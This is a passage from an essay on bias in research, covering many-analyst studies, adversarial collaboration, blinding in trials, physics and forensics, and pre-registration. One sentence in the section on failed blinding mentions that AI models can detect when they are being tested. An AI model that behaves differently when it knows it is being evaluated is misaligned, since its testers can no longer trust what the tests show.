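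Analysts agree more in other cases. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports at least five independent reanalyses of one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, but 74 per cent led to the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

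The wide spread among analysts mildly supports the argument about criticism, because it means that their errors are not all the same. The spread doesn't rule out a bias they share. For instance, all 73 immigration teams used the same survey, so if its questions were misleading, they could all be wrong in the same way.

### Did the teams' politics affect their results?

Before the teams began working with the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed answers. Only 7.7 per cent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. In 2022 the organisers reported that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Nate Breznau, one of the organisers, later re-examined the question with George Borjas, a Harvard economist known for arguing that immigration lowers the wages of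 some native workers.

Borjas and Breznau thought the earlier analysis could not have found an effect of ideology, because it controlled for the teams' modelling choices. If people with strong views choose models that suit those views, controlling for the choices hides the effect. Borjas and Breznau sorted 71 teams into 31 pro-immigration, 31 moderate and 9 anti-immigration, and compared their 1,253 estimates without controlling for modelling choices.

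The raw averages differed little, at 1.4 percentage points for the pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for the moderates and −1.9 for the anti-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau put the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams at 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Five choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow and which countries to include, together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that tended to give the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the most positive.

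Other participants had also scored each team's method from a written description, without seeing the results or knowing whose it was. Moderate teams scored highest on average (0.35 on a standardised scale), followed by anti-immigration teams (0.03) and pro-immigration teams (−0.33). The organisers assigned referees at random, which spreads individual quirks evenly but does not remove a preference that most referees share. Borjas and Breznau were therefore wrong to argue that random assignment ruled out any effect of the referees' politics on the comparison. Still, political sympathy is an unlikely explanation for the scores, because the referees mostly favoured immigration and gave the pro-immigration teams the lowest marks. A shared preference for conventional methods is more plausible, and Borjas and Breznau admit that the conventional methods need not be the right ones.

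If these estimates are correct, a few dissenters can make a group's average much more accurate. Measured against the moderate teams, which may have biases of their own, the adjusted results of the 31 pro-immigration teams are 2.7 points too high and those of the 9 anti-immigration teams are 5.7 points too low. With every team weighted equally, the average of all 71 is about half a point too high. Without the nine anti-immigration teams, it would be 1.35 points too high, nearly three times as far off.

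The estimates may well be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argued that they depended on an error in how Borjas and Breznau had coded disciplines. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), a post, explains that four teams that contradicted the hypothesis were each the only team in their category. Adjusting for category therefore effectively removed them, and their 80 estimates, from the comparison. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the 2022 paper.

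They were also suspicious of an effect that hardly appears in the raw data and becomes large only after an adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau had made the adjustment because disciplines teach different methods and may also attract people with different politics, but had not explained why it should reveal an otherwise hidden effect.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called the claim of a coding error false and saw no need for a correction. They had run 883 models and found an effect at the 10 per cent significance level in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found such an effect in three of them, the original model and two close relatives. Each side had decided which models were reasonable enough to count, and their dispute was about that freedom to choose.

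In *The new rule in economics* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman mocked the generous significance thresholds used in the exchange. The original paper gave a star to results significant at the 10 per cent level, and the reply gave one at 20 per cent. Readers told him that economists have long used the 10 per cent star, but nobody defended the 20 per cent star. Gelman also dislikes treating any threshold as decisive, and noted that even a noisy estimate is some evidence of an effect's direction if nobody has selected it from several.

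The evidence for an ideological effect is weak. It depends heavily on nine teams, one form of adjustment, and an experiment that wasn't designed to test for such an effect. Borjas and Breznau themselves call it exploratory. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should want. A reader of the post on the dispute said that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

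The dispute is a good example of the criticism Popper recommended. None of the participants was detached. Breznau was correcting a paper he had led, Borjas had a long record of controversial work on immigration, and Auspurg and Brüderl had published on the same hypothesis and found no effect. Yet within months of publication, readers knew which four teams the result depended on, because the data and code were public and critics had a reason to go through them. The community met two of Longino's conditions, since it had a place for criticism and the authors replied. But it lacked a shared standard for choosing among models, so the criticism exposed the weakness of the result without leading the parties to agree.

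### Rivals who agree on a test beforehand

Critics can agree on a shared standard before anyone knows whom it will favour. In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, rivals design a study together. They write down what each side predicts and which results would count against it, and usually have people with no stake in either theory run the experiment. The method ensures that the critics' biases differ, at least on the points where the rivals disagree.

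The Cogitate consortium used adversarial collaboration to test two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of each theory had mostly run their own experiments and interpreted the results in terms of that theory.

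Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, including Dehaene and Tononi, set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity, which they call ignition, when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image.

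*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*, again with the leaders of both camps as co-authors. The study used brain scanning, magnetic recording and electrodes inside the skull, with 256 participants in all. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. The prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared but showed no ignition when they vanished. The sustained synchronisation predicted at the back of the cortex did not appear either.

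Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of the workspace theory answered that participants had no reason to attend to an image's disappearance and may hardly have been conscious of it. This is a better defence than blaming the instruments, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, and other areas did respond clearly when it vanished. But Dehaene's side knew the task when they agreed to the prediction. Integrated information theorists suggested that too few electrodes covered the relevant areas, and emphasised other results that favoured their theory, such as activity at the back of the cortex that lasted as long as the image did.

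The consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists can reasonably protect the core of a theory after a failed prediction by revising the assumptions around it, though a theory that needs this repeatedly loses credit. The study therefore settled less than its organisers might have hoped, but two predictions failed, and because both camps had signed up to them, neither could easily deny that its theory had made them. Interest affected how each camp explained its failure, but the failures were still published. Popper's account does not require partisans to change their minds, as long as other people can see what happened. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further round of tests of the same two theories, in monkeys and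 mice, and Tononi is again a co-author.

An agreed test still covers only what the rivals dispute. In 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained in part that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims, which neither camp had required it to do. The method also needs a committed opponent who knows the subject well enough to design an experiment, and some fields may not have one. To pair researchers from the two ends of their scale, the organisers of the immigration study would have had to find half of each pair elsewhere, because nobody in the study had chosen 0.

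## What does blinding remove, and what does it leave?

Blinding can sometimes prevent an error that all the critics share, because it does not depend on anyone disagreeing. If every physicist measuring a quantity expects to find 11 but works without seeing the result, none can adjust the work to bring the result closer to 11.

### Clever Hans and the bright rats

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Hans also answered some strangers when von Osten was away, so a secret signal between the two seemed unlikely. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew trainers' signals, watched closely and found no trick.

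*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that solved the puzzle. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or nervous horse. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8 per cent of 49 trials if the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the answer. Hans got 3 of 31 answers right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the answer.

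Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. The horse was responding to tiny movements that people did not know they were making. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and raised their heads by a barely visible amount when the count reached the right number. Even after the explanation became public, spectators who knew what to look for still insisted that there were no movements to see.

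Von Osten had run his own experiments to test his belief that Hans could hear a question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly. He blocked the sound with ear-muffs or a placard. Hans answered wrongly in 19 of 20 trials with the sound blocked and correctly in all 28 trials with it unblocked, as von Osten had predicted. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right with the sound blocked, and did equally well when Pfungst asked no question. Von Osten had presumably given his usual unconscious signal only when he expected the horse to succeed. He was probably sincere, and he had produced almost perfect evidence for a false theory. Taking more care would not have helped, since he did not know what he was doing wrong.

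Sixty years later, Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, created such an expectation on purpose. By Rosenthal's later account, they gave each of twelve psychology students five laboratory rats of the same strain to train in a maze. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The students with the supposedly bright rats reported faster learning. Because the difference was small and there were only twelve students, the experiment is better evidence that expectations can affect such results than of how much they do.

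### Which person needs to be blind?

The students could have produced this difference by handling the "bright" rats more patiently, so that those rats really did learn faster, or by recording their runs more generously. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, use the standard medical names for these errors, performance bias and detection bias. Performance bias arises when the groups in a trial differ in their care or behaviour, apart from the treatment itself. Detection bias arises when assessors judge the groups' outcomes differently. The maze experiment can't separate the two, because the same students trained the rats and scored them.

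A clinical trial usually gives these jobs to different people, so researchers can blind some of them and not others. Blinding patients guards against errors that arise when they know which treatment they are getting. In a painkiller trial, a patient who knows he has the real drug may expect less pain and report less. One who knows he has the dummy pill may seek treatment elsewhere or drop out. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites reviews by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, who found that unblinded patients exaggerated the benefits they reported by 0.56 standard deviations, and that more people dropped out of the control group when patients knew which group they were in.

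The doctor or nurse who gives the treatment may pay more attention to patients on the new drug, or prescribe extra medicine to those on the placebo. Blinding this person keeps the rest of the care equal. Blinding the outcome assessor, who might rate how well a patient can bend a knee, protects the measurement even if the patient and doctor know which treatment was given. Often the assessor is the only person who can practically be blinded. A patient having psychotherapy will almost certainly know it, but an interviewer who doesn't know can still rate his depression, provided the patient doesn't reveal the treatment.

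Blinding the analyst stops him from choosing, among several defensible calculations, the one that favours the drug. No other form of blinding does this. An analyst who can see the group labels can still drop patients whose results count against the drug, even if nobody else in the trial knew which patients received it.

A reader cannot tell from the term "double blind" which of these people were blinded. According to training slides from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, 26 per cent of journal articles gave no information about blinding beyond those two words.

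### Hiding the answer from the analyst

The blinding of analysts is most developed in physics, where the standard account is Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005).

Suppose that a team is measuring a quantity whose true value is 10.0, and that the published value is 11. If the team sees its result at once, somebody will suspect a mistake. They check the equipment, find a correction that raises the result to 10.5, and go on looking until they are close to 11. Then they stop. Every correction they made may be sound, but they never found the ones that would have brought the result back down, because a result near 11 gave them no reason to look. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and consider it probably the most common kind in their field. In a blind analysis the same team would proceed differently:

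1. Before anyone sees a result, a computer picks a random number, here 3.7, and keeps it hidden.
2. The program adds this offset to the result, so the analysts see 13.7.
3. They cannot tell whether their result agrees with the published 11. It would if the offset were 2.7, but they don't know the offset. They have to decide which data to exclude and which corrections to make on other grounds.
4. When they are satisfied, they freeze the method.
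5. The program removes the 3.7, and they report 10.0.

The offset has to be large compared with the range of plausible answers, or the analysts could roughly guess the unblinded result. In KTeV, an experiment on a slight difference between matter and antimatter, the offset was drawn from a bell curve with a width of about 60. Theorists' predictions, in the same units, ranged from a few to about 15.

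An offset also leaves changes in the value visible. If a correction moves the displayed number from 13.7 to 13.4, the analysts know that the real result has fallen by 0.3, and someone who wanted a low result might be pleased. KTeV therefore let the computer decide at random whether to reverse the sign as well. A true 10.0 would then appear as either 13.7 or −6.3, and nobody could tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the real result. The team had to remove the sign reversal early because it needed to know the direction of changes to assess its errors fully.

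Other experiments need other forms of blinding. In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington asked his machinist to build an apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and did not learn the exact angle until he had finished the rest of his measurement of the electron. Physicists searching for a very rare event can hide the part of the data where it would appear and use the rest to settle their selection rules (cuts).

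Klein and Roodman calculate how small biases in the cuts can add up. An analysis starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90 per cent, so about 872 events should survive. If the analysts choose cuts that each keep 1 per cent more than they should in the region where they hope to find a signal, about 963 survive. The extra 91 events are about three times the random scatter (the square root of 872, or about 30), so a bias too small to notice in any one cut has produced what looks like a signal. They add that even a bias of 1 per cent per cut is not easy to achieve by tuning alone.

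Psychologists have adapted blind analysis by scrambling the labels that show which subjects were in which group. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that this takes at least two people, a data manager who scrambles the labels and an analyst who works on the scrambled data. In an essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged more fields to adopt blind analysis. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers may do further analysis once they have seen the answer, but should label it "post-blind" so that readers give it less credence. To the objection that a blinded team might miss harm to patients in a trial, he replied that a separate team with full information could monitor safety.

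### Does physics need it?

The evidence that physicists' expectations have distorted their results is suggestive at best. Richard Feynman told a story that after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge slightly too low, later physicists looked harder for errors when their results were well above his than when they were close to it. Klein and Roodman tried to test for this pattern by comparing several decades of measurements of four quantities with both the averages published at the time and the values physicists accept now. They used a standard measure of misfit that should come to about 83 if the measurements scatter only at random. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements clustered closer to what people already believed.

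Klein and Roodman admit that this does not prove bias, since experimenters who shared a technique would also have shared its faults. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, adds that the large shifts in the accepted values coincided with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques had come into use. He concludes that blinding addresses a problem that may not exist, and that it has real drawbacks, because an analyst who can't see the result may miss faults in the experiment or an unexpected discovery.

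His main example of a missed discovery is a story that Klein and Roodman tell as a point against their own position. A physicist looking for a rare decay concentrated on removing background, because an earlier experiment had shown that the decay hardly occurred. Then a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, saw it at about a hundred times the earlier limit. The physicist changed his settings and found a signal he could have seen on the first day. The story shows how a hidden region of the data could conceal a large effect, but this physicist was not working blind. He was misled by his trust in a published result, which is the sort of expectation blinding is meant to control.

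Golub ended with a saying of his mentor's, that experimental physics "was really all about Character". This treats detachment as a trait of the observer, and von Osten's case is a reason to doubt that such a trait is enough. Dunnington warned that it is easier than people realise to work unconsciously towards a certain value, and honest people are no less liable to do that. Golub is right that the size of the problem in physics is unknown, but blinding is often a small burden, since a hidden offset leaves the analyst free to examine almost everything except the final number.

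### What the trials show

Medicine has better evidence, because some trials had two assessors judge the same patients, one who knew which treatment each patient had received and one who did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were mostly matters of judgement, such as whether a patient had improved. The results were odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 36 per cent lower than the blinded assessors', which made the treatments look more effective.

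The unblinded assessors produced this bias by misjudging a median of only 3 per cent of patients. In an invented trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, a blinded assessor judges that 20 of the treated and 24 of the untreated are still ill, which gives an odds ratio of 0.79 (20/80 divided by 24/76). An unblinded assessor agrees about everyone except six treated patients, whom he counts as recovered. His odds ratio is 0.52 (14/86 divided by 24/76), about 35 per cent lower. The assessors agree on 97 per cent of the patients, but one finds a modest benefit and the other a large one. High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that none of them is biased.

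In 2013 the same group studied outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* reports that in 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 230 per cent. A larger update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, covering 66 trials and 9,451 patients, put the average exaggeration of odds ratios at 29 per cent.

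The MetaBLIND study, by Moustgaard and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. They took 1,153 trials from 142 reviews, each combining several trials of a treatment, and compared the trials that used blinding with those that did not. They found no average difference, whether blinding applied to patients, those treating them or those assessing the outcomes. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the odds ratios in unblinded trials were 1.01 times those in blinded trials, with a range of uncertainty from 0.86 to 1.19. Hróbjartsson was also the senior researcher on this study, and Moustgaard worked on the later update, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups of researchers.

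Both findings can hold because the comparisons differ. When two assessors judge the same patients, almost nothing differs between them except what they know. Trials that use blinding differ from trials that don't in many other ways, including size, funding and how carefully the researchers ran them, and some of these differences could offset the effect of blinding. Researchers who use both kinds of assessor may also have picked outcomes unusually easy to misjudge; if so, the bias in an ordinary trial would be smaller. The estimates are also closer than they look, because the 2012 result was a ratio of 0.64 with a range from 0.43 to 0.96, and a true ratio of about 0.9 would fit both it and MetaBLIND.

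*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* lists clear effects of unblinded assessment on subjective outcomes, but each figure comes from a single study. The 0.64 and the result for scales match those of Hróbjartsson's group, so they are not independent confirmation. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a broader review, rates the certainty of the evidence as low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within trials. That ranking seems right. The comparisons within trials are good evidence that knowing the treatment changes what assessors record. MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that any given unblinded trial has exaggerated its result by a third, though Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

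Many researchers omit blinding even where it would take little effort. Nautilus' *The Best Way to Reduce Research Bias Is Hiding in Plain View* describes a survey by Melissa Kardish and colleagues of 492 studies in ecology, evolution and animal behaviour. Of the experiments that an observer's expectations could have affected, only a little over 13 per cent reported blinding.

### Judging first and learning the context later

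Some examiners cannot stay blind until the end. A forensic scientist who interprets a mixture of DNA from a crime scene must eventually compare it with the suspect's profile. If she sees the profile first, she may read a faint trace as real when the suspect has that marker and as noise when he doesn't. In 2008 the biologist Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking. The examiner first interprets the crime sample alone and writes down which markers it contains and which are doubtful. A colleague gives her the suspect's profile only after she has done this. She never learns facts that have no bearing on the DNA, such as whether he has confessed.

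An experiment by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian in 2011 suggests why blinding might matter. In a rape case in the American state of Georgia, analysts who knew that another defendant had accused the suspect concluded that he could have contributed to the DNA mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA data, without the details of the case, to 17 examiners at another laboratory. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts. This was only one case, and the two laboratories may also have had different standards. But the 17 examiners disagreed with one another too, so the data were ambiguous enough for context to influence the judgement.

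The procedure allows an examiner to change her mind after seeing the profile. It adds a record of her first judgement, so a court can see what she changed and ask why. MacCoun said in 2015 that forensic laboratories were beginning to adopt simple forms of blind analysis.

### What blinding cannot hide

Blinding works only if researchers can hide whatever would reveal the answer and still see what they need for their work. Analysts on BABAR, a particle experiment in California, had to inspect a plot of decay times in which a lopsided pair of curves would have shown them the answer. They flipped one curve and shifted both by a hidden amount, and later found that merging the two was enough. But Klein and Roodman doubt that any technique works when a person has to inspect events one by one and decide which to keep. Much social research has the same problem. Whyte, for example, could not have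 spent years with Doc's gang without knowing whose side of a quarrel he was hearing.

Blinding can also fail without anybody noticing. Pfungst asked the horse Hans on which weekdays 14 dates fell, apparently with nobody present who knew the answers. Hans got four right, but his keeper was standing by and knew the days for those four. In a drug trial, a patient and his doctor can work out from a dry mouth or a slow pulse which pill he is taking. Cochrane's slides therefore distinguish whether researchers intended to blind the assessors from whether they succeeded. Researchers can ask people to guess the treatment, but the answers are hard to interpret, because a patient who has recovered will tend to guess that he had the real drug, and will often be right even if nothing gave it away. Testers of AI models have a similar difficulty when a model can detect that it is being tested.

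Even a perfect blind hides only the result at hand, and an experienced analyst may know in advance which methods tend to produce which results. In the immigration study, the organisers could have given the 73 teams data with scrambled outcomes, so that no team could try several models and keep the one whose result it liked. But a researcher who already knew that a certain way of measuring immigration usually makes its effects look harmful could still have chosen it for that reason, consciously or not. Blinding would have weakened any influence of the teams' politics without necessarily removing it.

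Blinding also does not affect which question researchers ask. A company can test its drug against an inadequate dose of a rival's, blind everyone involved, and get an unbiased answer to a question it chose because the answer would favour its own drug.

Spencer's problem is harder still. If somebody had given Froude the census tables with the country's name and the years removed, and asked him to estimate how many people were missing, he would not have known that he was calculating the Irish famine deaths. His patriotism could not have lowered the figure. But he would still have had to decide how fast a poor rural population grows and how many emigrants the records miss. For that he would have drawn on beliefs about such people that he already shared with educated Englishmen of his time, and blinding could not have removed them.

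## What does pre-registration prevent?

Pre-registration would have required Froude to write down his allowances for emigration and natural increase before he opened the census tables. The allowances might still have been wrong, but he could not have adjusted them after seeing how many deaths they implied.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Someone who tests a worthless drug on one outcome therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If he tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36, so he has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one. If he reports only that outcome, his readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5 per cent.

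An analyst who can choose among three outcomes, two rules for excluding patients and two ways of adjusting for age has 12 possible analyses. If there is no real effect, 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give a 46 per cent chance of at least one false positive. These analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four common practices: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the data, adjusting for sex, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. Together these raised the rate of false positives from 5 to 61 per cent.

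The analyst can influence the result without trying all 12 analyses and picking the best. He may look at the data, notice two patients with odd readings, exclude them for a sensible reason and run a single test. If the data had been different, he would have had no reason to examine those two patients and might have excluded others. Gelman and his colleague Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. The analyst can truthfully report that he ran one test, and like von Osten with his horse, he may not know that he influenced the result.

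### What a plan contains

Researchers who register a medical trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, have to state the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The trial's conclusion depends mainly on the primary outcome. Pre-registered plans in psychology often also specify the hypotheses, the measures, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical test.

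The plan's details matter because a vague plan lets the analyst make choices later. "Blood pressure" could mean the systolic or diastolic reading, at any visit. "Average systolic pressure after 12 weeks, in everyone assigned to a group" leaves the analyst far fewer choices. The researchers may still explore the data in other ways if they tell readers which analyses they had not planned.

In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have any results, and the journal agrees to publish the study however it turns out. The reviewers can object to a design while the researchers can still change it. The agreement also weakens the researchers' interest in a positive result, since they no longer need one to get published. Ordinary pre-registration leaves that interest intact and only limits how researchers can act on it.

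### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 of the later ones had. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57 per cent) and in 2 of the later ones (8 per cent).

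Twelve of the 25 later trials did show a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after), so later trials had not generally switched to comparing new drugs with effective treatments. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favoured positive results. They could not dismiss the possible effects of two other changes. Routine heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of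 the earlier ones.

The kind of outcome changed too. By a rough count from their tables, 16 of the earlier trials but only 4 of the later ones judged a treatment by measures such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival. This change does not explain the decline in successes, because successes also fell among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

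The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the comparison. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so researchers probably registered many of them after the work had begun. Registering late can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes if nobody has yet compared the treated and untreated patients, but they could make that comparison and still register before publication. Kaplan and Irvin rightly made no causal claim. The 12 trials with a benefit on a secondary measure show that researchers would have had plenty of opportunity to switch, but not how many of the earlier researchers had done so.

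### Registered reports and ordinary papers

The contrast in psychology is even larger. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 146 of the ordinary papers (96 per cent) and 31 of the registered reports (44 per cent).

The figure for ordinary papers is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, only about 80 per cent of the results would be positive. With the same chance of detection and a 5 per cent rate of false positives, a success rate of 44 per cent would mean that about half the hypotheses were true, which is believable.

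Some of the gap may reflect which studies become registered reports. Many registered reports repeated earlier experiments, and researchers often repeat an experiment because they doubt its result. But even those that tested new hypotheses supported them only about half the time. Researchers may also prefer a registered report when they expect to find nothing, since an ordinary journal might reject a null result. Such selection could explain a low rate of supported hypotheses among registered reports, but not the 96 per cent rate among ordinary papers.

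It is less clear that the plan itself makes the difference. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, left out registered reports and matched 193 studies with ordinary pre-registration to 193 similar studies without it. On average, 69 per cent of the results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68 per cent in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 participants against 537, but did not report significantly smaller effects. Van den Akker and colleagues concluded that pre-registration "did not appear to prevent P hacking", which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

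That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate was imprecise. The odds of a positive result in a pre-registered study could have been from 43 per cent lower to 80 per cent higher. The researchers had also chosen whether to pre-register. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the difference in registered reports comes from the journal's promise to publish, or from reviewers who hold researchers to the plan, and less from the plan itself.

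Parapsychology is an unusual test of pre-registration because most scientists think the effects it studies do not exist, so a significant result there is probably a false positive. Wiseman and Watt (2026) write in *Study preregistration* that parapsychologists had an early form of registered report long before other psychologists did, and that those reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles.

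### Do researchers keep to their plans?

A plan has little effect if researchers can depart from it without anyone noticing. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the protocol or registry entry written before the trial began. Following CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of guidelines for reporting trials, it accepted any change that the article declared.

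Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The researchers had left out 45 per cent of their planned secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without telling readers these were new.

The count of 58 makes the problem look worse than it was, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to include a trial. More seriously, thirteen trials did not report a planned primary outcome at all. Goldacre and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the changes made the treatments look better, but they cite earlier research in which switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials examined.

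Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected all 31 they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, but they had published unplanned ones.

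Editors at a third journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that a planned measure was poor. This is true, but CONSORT allows researchers to change a measure if they report and explain the change. The editors also had an interest in finding the discrepancies unimportant, because every letter criticised an article they had approved.

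Psychologists have done no better at declaring changes to their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the 27 studies published with a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Among the other 25, researchers disclosed every departure in one study, some departures in 15 and none in nine.

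Larger samples show similar problems. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, compared 300 studies with their plans. They found frequent undisclosed departures, and many plans were too vague to follow. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* covers 459 studies and reports that more than half left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added one, and 18 per cent changed the direction of a prediction. A researcher might, for example, predict that a treatment will raise anxiety, then report having predicted that it would lower anxiety.

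*The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,006 sports science articles published in 2024. Only 201 were pre-registered, and 134 of these stated a hypothesis. In 93 of those, the plan contained either no hypothesis or a different one. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 46 per cent of the pre-registered articles and 57 per cent of the rest. This modest gap is poor evidence of what pre-registration can do, since most of the pre-registered articles did not test a hypothesis from their plan.

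Bennett and colleagues also departed from their plan, and their case shows why departures can be harmless. They had intended to analyse four tiers of journals separately but found few articles in the lowest tier, so they merged it with the next. They reported the change and also published the analysis they had planned, which let readers judge whether the merger mattered.

Researchers may hide departures from a pre-registered plan because admitting them can damage their credibility. In *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists, 17 per cent of those who had pre-registered a study said they had lost credibility by deviating from a plan, or had encountered the concern that they would. If readers treat every change as a sign of cheating, honest researchers have a reason to keep quiet about sensible ones.

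The philosophical case for pre-registration also depends on how researchers handle changes to the plan. Popper valued severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail, and supporters argue that a public plan helps readers judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2024) denies this in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper’s Philosophy*, including when researchers may deviate from the plan. His objection is strongest when they deviate without saying so or report only the new analysis. When they publish both the planned and the new analysis, as Bennett and colleagues did, readers can at least see what the result would have been without the change.

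### A retracted paper about good practice

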